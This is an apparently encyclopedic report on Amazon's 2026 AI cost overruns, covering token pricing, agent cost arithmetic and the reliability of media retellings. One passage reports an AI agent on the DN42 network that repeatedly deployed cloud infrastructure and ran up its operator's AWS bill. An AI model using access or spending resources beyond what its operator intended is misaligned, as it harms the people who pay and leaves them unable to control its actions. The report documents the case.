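# Amazon's AI Cost Overruns of 2026

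## What was reported about Amazon's AI spending

In late July 2026, senior engineers at Amazon told colleagues that several internal AI projects had cost far more than planned. The largest project spent $1.8 million on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model and failed. The Financial Times made the cases public on 30 July, quoting the engineers' description of them as "catastrophically expensive". Amazon replied that the examples were small and isolated and did not reflect how its teams use AI.

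### Models, tokens and calls

The models are large language models, programs trained on a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to text. A user can ask the same model, in ordinary words, to summarise a contract, sort a list of names or write computer code. Claude is Anthropic's family of such models, and Sonnet is one line within it.

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens. Infor's *Tokens*, a help page from a maker of business software, defines these as the smallest units of text that a model processes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Third Bit's *How LLMs Work*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of "tokenization", which becomes two tokens, "token" and "ization". The notes also give a rule of thumb that 1,000 English words come to about 1,300 tokens, though two models can divide the same sentence differently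 and produce different counts. By that rule, a 200-word product description would be about 260 tokens long. Tokens are also the unit of payment. Anthropic measures the use of Claude in tokens and bills customers based on the count.

A call is one request to a model together with the model's answer. Besides a question, the request usually contains instructions, any documents the model needs and, in a longer exchange, the earlier parts of the conversation. All of this text is the context. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the room a model has for context to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text it was trained on. Infor explains that a call's total includes the tokens in both the request and the answer. A person typing into a chat window makes a call every minute or so and reads each answer, while a program can make thousands of calls an hour without anyone having to read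 the answers.

An AI agent makes a series of calls to a language model. Third Bit's *Glossary* describes an agent as an application that runs a language model in a loop of observing, planning and acting, with other software as its tools. An agent asked to fix a bug in a program, for example, may open a file, change a line, run a test, get an error and try a different change. Each round takes at least one call, and the number of rounds depends on how the work goes. Plenty of work with models doesn't need an agent, however. An ordinary program can go through a list of records and make one call for each. The job behind Amazon's largest overrun, which matched authors to products, could have run either way.

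Companies can build Claude into their own software through Amazon Bedrock, a product of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Documentation* describes Bedrock as a managed service that offers models from several AI companies, including Anthropic and Amazon itself, through a single API. An API is a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. The customer's program sends a request and gets the answer back, and the customer has no servers to maintain. Anthropic's *What is Amazon Bedrock?* describes the service to Anthropic's own customers in almost the same words, and the first sample call in AWS's *Overview* of Bedrock goes to a Claude model.

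Amazon sells access to Claude and also uses Claude for its own work. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* emphasized the irony that AWS was selling other companies the means to control such costs while Amazon's own teams overspent. That irony is fair, but the article's explanation for the overspending is weaker. It said Amazon had left those safeguards off, but cited nobody who knew the project, and Amazon's ownership of Bedrock doesn't show that the failed job ran through Bedrock.

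### The meeting of 28 July

In a presentation at a staff meeting, the engineers said that moving tasks from conventional programming to AI models had led to "unplanned" spending by teams. *Amazon dépense par erreur 1,8 M$ en utilisant une IA Claude*, published by the French developers' site Developpez.com, dates the meeting to Tuesday 28 July.

In conventional programming, an engineer writes the rules for a task, and a computer then applies them at very little cost per run. Moving such a task to a model can mean that the model writes the program, in which case the company pays for the writing and then runs the code like any other. It can also mean that the model does the task itself, in which case the company pays for calls as long as the work continues. The engineers' description fits the second meaning better because they spoke of models replacing conventional programming, not helping with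 it, though their wording does not quite exclude the first.

The Financial Times published its account two days later, on Thursday 30 July, citing several unnamed people "familiar with the matter". OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects*, a brief that carries the newspaper's headline and opening, gives two causes for the overruns: mistakes in how Amazon had deployed AI, and a lack of spending controls. Without controls, the excess spending that a mistake starts can continue. A company that caught each mistake within a day could make a great many of them without running up large bills. The Financial Times also concluded that even the biggest technology companies have trouble bringing AI into their daily operations without overspending. Technology sites picked up the story the same day, and TechRadar's *Amazon admits it accidentally shelled out $1.8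 million for Claude to finish* (2026) retold it on 4 August.

### The three projects

The most expensive project was meant to match details about authors with listings in Amazon's online shop. This is harder than it looks because two writers may share a name, one writer may publish under several, and a listing may give only a surname and an initial. Fixed rules handle such cases poorly, but a language model can use the rest of the listing to choose between candidates, so it is understandable that a team would try one.

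*Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI*, an article on the payments-industry news site PYMNTS that relays what the newspaper's sources said, puts the spending on Claude Sonnet at $1.8 million. That was 860% over budget, or 9.6 times the planned amount. Amazon took five months to detect the overspending, and the deployment failed. Developpez.com says the team never delivered the job, but it is unclear whether the matches were poor or the system never produced usable ones.

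A second project, to build financial auditing tools, incurred about $541,000 in unexpected costs. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* noted the irony of overspending on auditing tools. The $541,000 is only the excess, while the $1.8 million is the total Amazon spent on author matching, including the amount it had budgeted. Without the budget for the auditing tools, it is impossible to calculate that project's overrun as a percentage or tell whether it was proportionally as large as the one for author matching.

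The smallest of the three overruns came from a project to shorten delivery times in Amazon's logistics network. It added $134,000 in unplanned spending and, according to TechSpot, went unnoticed for more than two weeks. That is short compared with five months, but still a long time to leave a fault running in a program that can make calls day and night.

Only the author-matching project appears in this coverage as a failure. The auditing tools and the delivery project cost more than Amazon expected, but reporters did not say how either turned out.

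### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

The engineers told the meeting that mistakes with AI models had become "catastrophically expensive", while similar mistakes in conventional systems were "trivially cheap". This is a narrower claim than saying that AI costs too much, since a project could be good value when it runs as intended but ruinous when someone sets it up badly.

TechSpot attributes the difference to how the costs arise. Teams can predict the cost of the infrastructure that runs a conventional system, but the cost of a model varies with how often a program calls it and how the program uses it. A faulty program that repeats a step a million times mostly wastes computer time, but if that step calls a model, every repetition adds tokens to the bill.

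Little has been reported about which mistakes the three teams made. The Next Web gives two realistic examples of how such bills come about in general, a program stuck in a loop sending the same request and a job run on the entire catalogue when a sample would have done, but it attributes neither to anyone who attended the meeting. In one or more of the projects, the team may simply have misjudged how many tokens a sound design would use.

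A senior Amazon employee's remark to the Financial Times lends some support to that possibility. The employee said it was "difficult to figure out how much anything" to do with AI costs. This is only one person's remark, and it is ambiguous. The employee may have meant that it is hard to estimate a project's cost before it starts, or to find out afterwards what it has spent. Either difficulty would help explain the overruns, because a team needs both a reliable estimate and a record of its spending to notice that a project is costing more than it should.

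The Financial Times reported that engineers wanted "automated" guardrails for future projects, among other measures to hold costs down. TechSpot adds that the plans included better real-time tracking of spending, and The Next Web describes the guardrails as caps on what a project can spend. The word "guardrails" could cover both, though only a cap would stop the spending without someone having to notice it.

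### Amazon's reply

In a two-sentence response, an Amazon spokesperson said that the company was experimenting with AI as it would with any new technology, and was learning and improving as it went, including in "how we drive cost efficiencies". The spokesperson also objected to "cherry-picking small, isolated examples where teams are learning from one another" and presenting them as "business as usual".

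Reports disagree about where this statement came from. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot attribute it to an internal Amazon presentation, while PYMNTS says a spokesperson sent it the statement. The PYMNTS account is much more likely, because PYMNTS was describing a message it had received itself. A complaint about cherry-picking also makes sense as a reply to journalists, but makes very little sense in a talk where Amazon's own engineers had chosen the examples.

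The statement disputes what the cases mean, but not the figures. It does not deny that Amazon spent $1.8 million on the author-matching project, or that five months passed before anyone noticed. This doesn't confirm the figures, since companies often decline to discuss internal numbers whether or not they are accurate, but Amazon would have had a reason to correct them if it could have done so easily.

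Amazon has a good case for calling the overruns "small." Tom's Hardware, which was hardly sympathetic, compared them with quarterly revenue of more than $181 billion. "Isolated" is harder to judge. According to PYMNTS, the engineers told staff that the overspending was not a one-time thing. This does not necessarily contradict the spokesperson, because three overruns could still be rare among all the projects in which Amazon uses AI. The engineers chose their examples for the lessons they offered, not as a representative sample, which fits Amazon's description of teams "learning from one another." But examples chosen this way also cannot show that the other projects kept to their budgets, which limits what the spokesperson can claim.

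## What the figures and the retellings support

Retellings of the author-matching case give the amount spent and the size of the overrun but not the budget. An overrun of 860% means Amazon spent 9.6 times what it had planned. If $1.8 million was the total spent, the budget was $187,500 and the excess was $1,612,500.

Some outlets treated the $1.8 million as the excess over budget. Tom's Hardware treated it as both the excess and the total, writing that "cost overruns reached $1.8 million" and, a paragraph later, calling the same sum a bill. If $1.8 million is the excess, it is 8.6 times the budget, so the budget was about $209,000 and the project spent about $2.01 million.

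| | $1.8 million is the total | $1.8 million is the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for author matching | $187,500 | about $209,000 |
| Excess on author matching | $1,612,500 | $1,800,000 |
| Total spent on author matching | $1,800,000 | about $2,009,000 |
| Excess on all three projects | $2,287,500 | $2,475,000 |

The first reading has better support. PYMNTS, relaying the newspaper's sources, reported that Amazon "spent $1.8 million" on the matching, and OODA Loop also gives the figure as money spent on Claude. The budget comes out near $200,000 on either reading, even if someone wrote "860% over budget" to mean 860% of the budget, which is a common mistake.

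However, the reporting does not support a figure as exact as $187,500. "$1.8 million" is a round number that could mean anything from $1.75 million to $1.85 million, so the budget could have been between about $182,000 and $193,000.

### The $2.5 million total

Several retellings add the three cases together. *Amazon burns through $1.8 million on failed Claude project*, on the German site it-daily.net, gives a total of around $2.5 million in "unplanned spending". The same total appears in Shopifreaks' *Amazon burned $1.8M on a Claude project that ran 860% over budget* (2026), a brief on an e-commerce news site, and in *Leaked Amazon Documents Detail $1.8 Million Overrun*, a post by lokamoka820 on the MalwareTips forum.

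The three figures, $1.8 million, $541,000 and $134,000, do add up to $2,475,000, but only the last two are overruns. The $1.8 million includes about $187,500 that Amazon had planned to spend, so the overruns on the three projects total about $2.3 million. The $2.5 million isn't the projects' total cost either, because it leaves out whatever Amazon had budgeted for the auditing tools and the delivery project. It overstates the overruns by only about 8%, too little to change anyone's view of the story.

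### The overruns and Amazon's revenue

Tom's Hardware calculated that the excess spending was less than 0.1% of what Amazon makes in a month. This is true, but the actual share is much smaller. Amazon (2026) reported net sales of $181.5 billion for the first quarter of 2026, or $60.5 billion a month. The combined excess of $2.3 million is roughly 0.004% of that monthly figure, or less than two minutes of sales. Based on the $200.6 billion that Amazon (2026) reported for the second quarter, the monthly share is closer to 0.003%.

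"Makes" could also mean profit. Amazon's operating income, what remains of its sales after operating costs, was $23.9 billion in the first quarter. The excess is about 0.03% of one month's operating income. About 300 projects with the same average excess, all in a single quarter, would cost Amazon 1% of its operating income. The Next Web quoted Corey Quinn, a specialist in AWS costs, mocking the idea that an unexpected "bill with two commas" was a hardship for Amazon.

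All of this supports the spokesperson's word "small". But revenue only shows how easily Amazon can absorb a loss, and a company this size could absorb many badly run projects. The budget of roughly $190,000 is a better basis for judging how well Amazon controlled this project, and the overrun was enormous relative to that budget.

### One source and many retellings

All three cases go back to the Financial Times and its unnamed sources. None of the retellings cites anyone else who was at the meeting. The only reporting PYMNTS added was a statement it got from Amazon.

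The number of outlets that carried the story is therefore weak evidence that the figures are right. Some of them plainly worked from one another, and their articles agree mostly because of copying. The Next Web credits Tom's Hardware for the two smaller cases. The it-daily.net article makes the same comparison with 0.1% of a month's revenue as Tom's Hardware, also wrongly places Amazon's statement in an internal presentation, and has almost the same sentence about AI agents and the senior engineers "they are tied to".

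Retelling also made the evidence sound stronger than it was. OODA Loop and PYMNTS describe people familiar with the matter recounting what engineers had told colleagues. TechSpot says the Financial Times "reviewed" internal discussions. The it-daily.net article opens by mentioning internal documents, and a later post on the MalwareTips forum describes leaked documents "released this week". The Financial Times's sources may well have shown it slides from the presentation, though neither OODA Loop nor PYMNTS mentions any. This matters because a document could settle whether $1.8 million was the total or the excess, while someone's memory of a talk might not.

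The background that outlets added needs the same caution. Tom's Hardware wrote that AWS itself had "reported several outages" caused by mistakes of AI coding bots earlier in the year, and TechSpot and it-daily.net repeated the link to AI as fact. Amazon disputes the link. It acknowledged one interruption and blamed a misconfigured role (a wrongly set access permission), which it said could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It called the Financial Times' claim of a second event "entirely false". Amazon has an obvious interest in this account, but the retellings omit the dispute entirely.

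### TechRadar's headlines

TechRadar published its article on 4 August, five days after the original, and gave it at least three headlines. Many readers saw the social media version, *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). According to the Apple News headline, Amazon "admits" that it accidentally paid $1.8 million for Claude "to finish its menial coding tasks". According to the page's own title, Amazon "quietly burned" the money on an AI coding project. Together, these headlines contain four claims that the earlier reporting doesn't establish.

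The first is that AI agents ran up the bills. The opening of the Financial Times article, as OODA Loop reproduces it, refers to AI models and does not mention agents. Neither does PYMNTS. The claim seems to have come from Tom's Hardware, which made a general remark that token spending had risen sharply with the deployment of agents, right beside the engineers' complaint about expensive mistakes. A day later, Shopifreaks wrote that mistakes became expensive "after AI agents began doing the coding". By 4 August, agents were the subject of TechRadar's headline.

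An agent may still have been involved, but a fixed program could also have done the matching. A fixed program's bill depends mainly on how many listings someone gives it and how often it repeats a call, while an agent's bill also depends on how many steps it chooses to take. Calling the system an agent suggests that the model made the expensive choices, when the problem may have been a setting that a person chose.

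"Coding task" is also doubtful, because every detailed account describes the project's purpose as matching records. Claude may have written some of the software for that job. The phrase was already in Tom's Hardware's headline on 30 July, above an article that described the job correctly. The distinction matters because spending $1.8 million on writing a program is a different failure from spending it on running one. "To finish" is wrong, since the deployment failed.

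Whether Amazon "admitted" anything depends on how strictly the word is defined. The spokesperson conceded that there were "examples where teams are learning from one another", but was complaining about cherry-picking, and gave no figure, named no project and did not mention Claude. The engineers were much franker, but they were talking to colleagues, and their remarks are public only because unnamed people repeated them. It would have been accurate to say that Amazon did not dispute the figures.

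The coverage quotes senior engineers, an unnamed senior employee and a spokesperson. The senior employee could be one of the "executives", but nobody identified them as one, and they were describing how hard it is to work out what AI costs rather than explaining the bills.

### Causes that appeared later

*亚马逊员工让AI写代码误烧1215万元* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the most confident account of what went wrong, but it is also among the furthest from the source. According to the headline of this Chinese article, dated 4 August, an Amazon employee let AI write code and spent 12.15 million yuan by mistake. A technology outlet uploaded the article to the open publishing platform of Phoenix (凤凰网), a large news portal.

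In this version, a single engineer used Claude to write the matching program. A review found that the program had no limit on calls to the model, so it kept sending requests in a loop until someone noticed the cost while reconciling the accounts. Executives described the case at an internal meeting, and Amazon now requires a person to review all AI-written code.

The article names no source for the review, and none of these details appears in OODA Loop or PYMNTS. Some resemble material that other outlets had already published in a different form. The Next Web had given a program stuck in a loop as an example of how such bills can arise, and the article reports the loop as a finding. The rule about reviewing code may be a garbled version of the mandatory peer review for access to live systems that Amazon announced after the earlier AWS interruption. The loop is still a plausible explanation,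 since it would account for a large excess and for a job that never produced anything useful. But 凤凰网 gives no reason to prefer it to a poor estimate or a job run on far too many listings.

The Next Web blamed the overspending partly on using Sonnet by default when Haiku, a smaller Claude model, costs a third as much. With Haiku, the same use would still have cost $600,000, more than three times the budget, so the choice of model doesn't explain the whole overrun.

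According to the MalwareTips post, Amazon's engineers attributed the overruns to AI companies' switch from monthly subscriptions to charging by the token. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot had both described that switch as an industry trend, without attributing the point to the engineers. The switch could explain this project's overrun only if the team had budgeted for one kind of pricing and then been charged under another, and nobody reported that this happened. The deployment mistakes and missing controls that OODA Loop cites remain the best-supported causes, although they are too general to show what any one team did.

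### What remains unreported

The largest gap in the coverage is the technical cause of each overrun. No reliable account gives the number of calls, the length of the requests or the number of listings in the author-matching job. Any one of these would help to tell a faulty program from a bad estimate. The coverage does not identify the team either, or show whether the people who set the budget also ran the system.

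It is also unclear whether the matching system ever went live. PYMNTS describes a deployment "failing", which could mean that the system went into use and worked badly, but it-daily.net says the project was "never deployed" and Shopifreaks says it never shipped. If the system did go live, Amazon may have got some use out of it before giving up. Otherwise, the whole $1.8 million went on building, testing or processing records for a product that nobody used.

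The $1.8 million could be the published price of the tokens, a discounted price that Amazon actually paid, or an internal charge from one Amazon department to another. An outside customer pays Anthropic or AWS a published price per token, but Amazon may well have agreed special terms with Anthropic for its own use of Claude, because the two companies do so much business together. *Anthropic and Amazon agree $100bn AI infrastructure deal*, an article on FT中文网, the Financial Times' Chinese site, describes Anthropic's commitment to spend more than $100 billion on chips and computing power from Amazon.

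If the spending was reported at the published price, the loss to Amazon as a whole may have been smaller than the headlines suggest. This would not affect the 860% figure as long as the team budgeted at the same prices. If the team budgeted at a discount and the engineers then reported the spending at the full rate, part of the overrun would come only from the difference in prices.

No one has reported how many of Amazon's AI projects stayed within their budgets. The Next Web wrote that the cases involved a small number of groups in a corporate workforce of roughly 300,000, but most of those employees don't run projects that call a model thousands of times. A useful comparison would be with the total number of such projects, which Amazon has not published.

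## How model use turns into a large bill

Providers of language models charge one price for input tokens, the text a program sends, and another for output tokens, the text the model writes back. For a job that runs a model over a list of records, the bill is:

cost = records × calls per record × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The token counts in the formula are averages per call. The formula cannot reconstruct the bill for Amazon's author-matching job without the real numbers, but it shows how a job can cost many times its budget even when no single mistake is very large.

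### What Sonnet costs

In mid-2026, Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect on 27 May. Output tokens cost more because a model has to generate them one at a time, as Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a study of coding agents. The coverage of Amazon's project does not say which version of Sonnet the team used, but every version on the list has the same standard price for requests of up to 200,000 tokens. Customers who use Sonnet through Amazon Bedrock pay the same rates, except that the two newest versions on the list cost 10% more if customers want the processing to stay within a particular region.

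Prices have fallen since then. Anthropic's October 2026 documentation page, *Pricing*, lists Sonnet 5.5 at $2 for input and $10 for output. Anthropic also gives discounts to some large customers, on jobs that can wait, and on text that a program sends repeatedly. The sums below use the standard mid-2026 prices, so they tend to be high.

At $3 per million input tokens, $1.8 million buys 600 billion tokens, or roughly 450 billion English words. The same money buys 120 billion output tokens. The author-matching project would have used both kinds, so at standard prices its total would have been between 120 billion and 600 billion tokens.

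### A worked example

In a hypothetical job, a program calls Sonnet once for each record. Each request is 3,000 tokens, enough for instructions, a product listing and some details of several candidate authors. Each answer is 300 tokens and gives the model's choice with a short explanation. The input costs $0.009 and the output $0.0045, so each call costs $0.0135, and a million records cost $13,500.

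When a call costs just over a cent, an engineer has little reason to worry about the bill while building the program. Testing it on 1,000 records costs $13.50. Spending $1.8 million at this price would take about 133 million calls, or about ten calls a second for five months. A program can keep up that rate day and night by having a few dozen requests open at once.

Now suppose the team gets three things wrong. The list turns out to hold 2.4 million records, because the shop has separate listings for different editions of the same book. The program makes two calls per record, because someone added a second call to check the first. The real listings are also longer than the ones the team tested, so both the requests and the answers are twice as long as expected. The bill is then 2.4 × 2 × 2 = 9.6 times the estimate, or $129,600 instead of the planned $13,500.

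That is the same ratio as in Amazon's case. A competent engineer could make any of the three errors. Separately, one would cause an overrun of 140% and the other two would cause overruns of 100% each. These percentages add up to 340%, but the errors multiply, so the true overrun is 860%. An overrun of that size therefore doesn't have to come from a program running out of control, though the cause at Amazon remains unknown.

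The length of a call is probably the easiest of these quantities to get wrong, because much of a request is text that no person typed. A program that lets the model use tools, such as a text editor or a web browser, has to send a description of them with each request. Anthropic estimates that its standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 input tokens, more than twice the length of the whole example request. Attached documents can be much longer. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a 500-kilobyte research paper at about 125,000. Attaching that paper to the example call would raise the call's price from just over one cent to 39 cents.

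Output can grow just as easily. If the team asks the model to explain its choice at length and the answer goes from 300 tokens to 1,300, the cost of the call more than doubles, to $0.0285, even though the request has hardly changed. Output costs five times as much per token as input, so lengthening the answer adds more to the bill than lengthening the instructions by the same amount.

### Why agents cost more

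In the example, one call deals with one record. An agent needs several calls, and the model retains nothing between them. The program therefore sends the model the whole history each time: the original instructions, everything the model has written so far and everything its tools have returned. The agents that Bai and colleagues studied worked this way.

Suppose that the first request has c tokens and that each step adds a tokens to the history. The first step then sends c tokens, the second c + a, the third c + 2a, and so on up to c + (n − 1)a at step n. The total input over n steps is:

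nc + an(n − 1)/2

The first part, nc, is the number of tokens used to send the starting text n times. The second part is the number used to resend what the agent has gathered, and it grows with the square of the number of steps. With c = 3,000 and a = 1,000, ten steps send 30,000 + 45,000 = 75,000 input tokens. If the model writes 300 tokens at each step, the ten steps cost $0.27 at Sonnet's prices, 20 times as much as the single call.

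| Steps | Input tokens | Cost | Multiple of the single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | $0.0135 | 1 |
| 10 | 75,000 | $0.27 | 20 |
| 20 | 250,000 | $0.84 | 62 |
| 40 | 900,000 | $2.88 | 213 |
| 100 | 5,250,000 | $16.20 | 1,200 |

Going from ten steps per record to twenty roughly triples the cost. If a team budgeted for ten steps and the agent took about 38, nearly four times as many, the bill would be 9.6 times the budget, about as far over as Amazon's was.

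Most of this money goes on text that the model has already seen. If an agent opens a 2,500-token web page at the second of twenty steps, it sends the page again with each of the eighteen remaining requests. That adds 45,000 tokens and 13.5 cents for a page the agent may have needed only once. If each step adds a similar amount of text, total input grows quadratically with the number of steps, rather than exponentially, as Bai and colleagues describe it. Even so, an estimate that assumes every step costs the same can be badly wrong.

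Real agents can cost more or less than the formula gives. Some shorten their history as they go, which slows the growth, and the discount for repeated text makes resending it much cheaper. But an agent can also read a very long file in one step and then resend it with every later step.

For a million records, the single-call program costs $13,500 and the ten-step agent $270,000. A team that budgeted for a fixed program and then built an agent would have been far over budget even if the agent had worked perfectly.

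### Faults that keep running

Several common faults make a job call the model more often without stopping it. The Next Web explained the Amazon bills by saying that a badly configured model job keeps running and billing, whereas faulty code produces an error and crashes. That contrast is too sharp, because ordinary programs often get stuck in loops without crashing, and a job that uses a model can also crash. The effect of the faults that add calls is easy to calculate with the same invented job.

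Retries are one way a bill can grow. Programs that depend on a network normally repeat failed requests, which is sensible when the failure is temporary. But suppose that for 5% of the records, the model always answers in a format the program can't read, and the program tries each of these records 100 more times. The job then makes 6 million calls instead of the planned 1 million, and costs $81,000. The other 95% of the records go through normally, so the results look almost complete. The provider bills for tokens and can't tell that the program discarded the unreadable answers, so it charges full price for them.

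A job can also process the same records too often. Suppose the team wants the program to process only new listings each night, but a scheduling mistake makes it process all one million records. Each run then costs $13,500, or about $2 million over five months. The matches are correct each morning, but most are the same as the day before.

Another mistake is to run a test on the whole catalogue instead of a sample, which may happen because of one line in a settings file. A trial on 10,000 records costs $135, while the same program on 100 million listings costs $1.35 million.

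An agent may also never finish. An engineer may tell it to continue until a test passes or until it finds a match. If the test contains a mistake, or the right author isn't in the database, the agent never meets that condition. It keeps trying other approaches and adding the results to its history, so each attempt costs more than the last. After 100 steps, a single record has cost $16.20.

The same faults cost very little in ordinary code. Anthropic, for example, rents out containers, which are small isolated computers for running ordinary programs, at $0.05 an hour beyond a free allowance. At that price, a program stuck in a loop for five months would cost about $180. A single model call in the example costs as much as 16 minutes in a container, which is enough time for an ordinary program to compare two names many millions of times.

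An ordinary program usually runs on a fixed number of machines, so a fault that makes it do ten times the work slows it down. Users complain or the job misses its deadline, but the machines cost the same. Calls to a model run on the provider's machines, and the provider will usually run the extra work as long as the customer stays within its rate limit, the number of requests or tokens the provider accepts in a given time. This limit may be very high for a large customer. The job finishes on time, and the extra work appears only in the bill.

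All this supports the contrast Amazon's engineers drew between cheap and expensive mistakes for mistakes that repeat work, but not for mistakes in general. An ordinary programming error that puts the wrong price on a popular product or deletes customers' orders can easily cost more than $1.8 million without using any tokens.

### Agents that buy other services

The formula covers only tokens, but an agent can also spend money through its tools. Agents routinely spend small amounts this way. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so each search costs a cent, almost as much as the call in the example. The search results then count as input tokens in the calls that follow. An agent with access to a cloud account can spend much more by renting servers.

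The best-known case began on 9 May 2026, when an account presenting itself as a friendly AI agent asked to join DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise with the technology that connects the large networks of the internet. The agent wrote that its user wanted an index of the network, and that the AWS key it had received would expire the following week. Its operator shut it down after about 24 hours and faced an AWS bill of $6,531.30, according to *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026).

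Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, reports that the operator later said AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894, less than a third of the original. The operator said the charge arose because the agent had deployed the same CloudFormation template many times. A CloudFormation template is a file that describes a set of servers and other services. AWS creates the whole set each time someone deploys the file, so the agent ended up with many copies. Kelly points out that the bill was for infrastructure, which a count of the agent's tokens would not have included.

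The evidence for all this is thin. Kelly notes that it rests on Lan Tian's account and on what the operator wrote, and that outsiders could not consult the original messages. The email that announced the bill also asked for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so the operator had a reason to make the bill sound painful. One DN42 member suspected a scam on the first day, partly because the request didn't read as though an agent had written it. Lan Tian's post appears under the category "Fun", and the word "bankrupted" looks like a joke. The post also covers attempts to catch the agent in "tarpits", traps designed to keep a language model busy, so the agent was hardly working under normal conditions.

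Even so, an agent could plausibly run up a large bill this way. Anyone with permission to create servers can create too many, and an agent can do it faster than a person and without checking the price. But this does not explain Amazon's largest overrun, because the $1.8 million was spent on Claude itself.

### How many tokens agents use in practice

The examples so far assume that an agent's steps are regular and that someone could know their number in advance. Bai and colleagues tested how far this is true. They used 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, with tests that check whether each proposed fix works. Agents running on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, attempted every task four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. Because these tasks are much longer than matching an author to a listing, the amounts do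 not carry over to Amazon's job, though the patterns may.

On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a conversation about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single question about code. Anyone who budgets for agents based only on experience with chat will underestimate the bill by a factor of a thousand or more.

Input made up most of the cost, as expected from the formula for the agent loop. Bai and colleagues split each Sonnet 4.5 run into five phases, from setup to final checks, and calculated the cost of each type of token. In every phase, the largest expense was text the model had already processed in an earlier step, even though such text is billed at a discount. At Anthropic's standard prices, an output token costs 50 times as much as a token of this repeated input. (Bai and colleagues put the ratio at roughly 80, which doesn't match the price list.)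 Repeated input still cost more in total than output because there was so much of it.

In one run examined closely, the cost of the repeated text rose slowly and steadily, while sudden jumps came from particular actions, such as opening a new file, running tests or writing a script. This is only one run, but it agrees with the arithmetic. New material adds one charge when the agent first brings it in and a smaller charge at each later step.

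#### Variation between runs

Bai and colleagues found that the same agent can use up to 30 times as many tokens on one run of a task as on another. That figure is an extreme. For a typical task, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Tasks that cost more on average also varied more from run to run.

A later study, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), found less variation. It also used tasks from SWE-bench Verified but varied how each task was described to the agent, from giving it the fix to giving it only the raw output of the failing tests. Token use varied by a factor of 1.34 between runs with the same description, and the choice of description did not affect this spread. The two studies' results are not strictly comparable, because the gap between the highest and lowest runs depends partly on how many runs there are. But both suggest that the ordinary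 variation between runs is far smaller than thirtyfold.

#### Spending and success

Using more tokens did not reliably produce better results. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each agent on each task by cost and compared how often they succeeded. Success rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents opened and edited the same files again and again. A high bill is therefore not a sign that an agent is making progress. The extra spending may still have been useful, because a run that starts badly needs more steps to recover, and some of the expensive runs might have failed if someone had stopped them sooner.

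Models that used more tokens generally solved more tasks, but there were exceptions. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 did well at low cost, while Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, had the highest cost and the lowest success rate. Sonnet 4.5 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. At Sonnet's full input price, those extra tokens would cost at least $4.50 per task, though the discount for repeated text would reduce that considerably.

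All eight models solved 230 of the tasks, and all eight failed another 100. The models generally used more tokens on the tasks they failed. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues think this is probably because models can't reliably recognise a hopeless task and give up, so they keep exploring, retrying and rereading. If so, a failing project can cost more than one that is succeeding.

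#### Predicting the cost

Human judgement of a task's difficulty was a poor guide to its cost. Software developers had estimated how long each of the 500 tasks would take a person. Tasks with longer estimates tended to use more tokens, but the rank correlation was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. About 7% of the tasks expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour.

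The models did not do much better at predicting their own use. Bai and colleagues let each agent look through the code and run preliminary commands, then asked it to estimate, without attempting the fix, how many tokens it would need. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's predictions of its output tokens, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation. Every model's estimates were also too low, particularly for input tokens. For Sonnet 4.5, predicting a task's token use cost about a third as much as doing the task, and for the two older Sonnet models it cost more than twice as much.

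This largely excuses a team that goes over budget on a single long task, but it is a much weaker excuse for a job that does the same thing to a million records. Across that many records, expensive and cheap ones average out, so the team needs to know only the average cost. Even if the standard deviation, a measure of how far costs typically lie from the average, were twice the average itself, a random trial of 1,000 records would typically miss the true average by only about 6%. In the invented job, such a trial costs $13.50 with single calls, or $270 with a ten-step agent. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* similarly found the distribution of costs "cheaply predictable" even though individual runs differ.

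Chance variation between runs is therefore a poor explanation for spending 9.6 times the budget on a large job. Wrong assumptions explain it much better. A trial would reveal some of them, such as underestimating the length of listings or planning for ten steps when the agent needs 38. It would not reveal that the schedule repeats the whole job every night, or that the catalogue has more than twice the expected number of records, because neither changes the cost of processing one record.

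## Why overspending can go unnoticed for months

A small trial cannot reveal a job that repeats itself every night. Someone has to find that kind of fault in the spending, and the excess grows until they do:

loss = excess spending per day × detection delay

The detection delay is the time from when the excess spending starts to when someone notices it. The formula assumes they then stop the job immediately.

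### Daily rates at Amazon

Amazon's largest overrun went unnoticed for five months. If the project spent its $1.8 million evenly over that time, it spent about $12,000 a day. The delivery project's $134,000 excess built up over more than two weeks, an average of at most about $9,600 a day.

The $12,000 includes planned spending. Excluding the implied budget of $187,500, the excess on author matching was $10,750 a day. The two jobs overspent at similar rates, but the author-matching job went unnoticed for up to eleven times as long. If Amazon had caught it after two weeks, the excess would have been about $150,000 instead of $1.6 million. If "more than two weeks" means three, the delivery project overspent by only $6,400 a day, but the delay still explains most of the difference between the two losses.

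At $12,000 a day, the author-matching project would have used up its budget on day 16. Anyone checking spending against a daily plan could have seen the problem sooner. If the budget was meant to last the full five months, it allowed $1,250 a day, and the project was spending 9.6 times that from the start.

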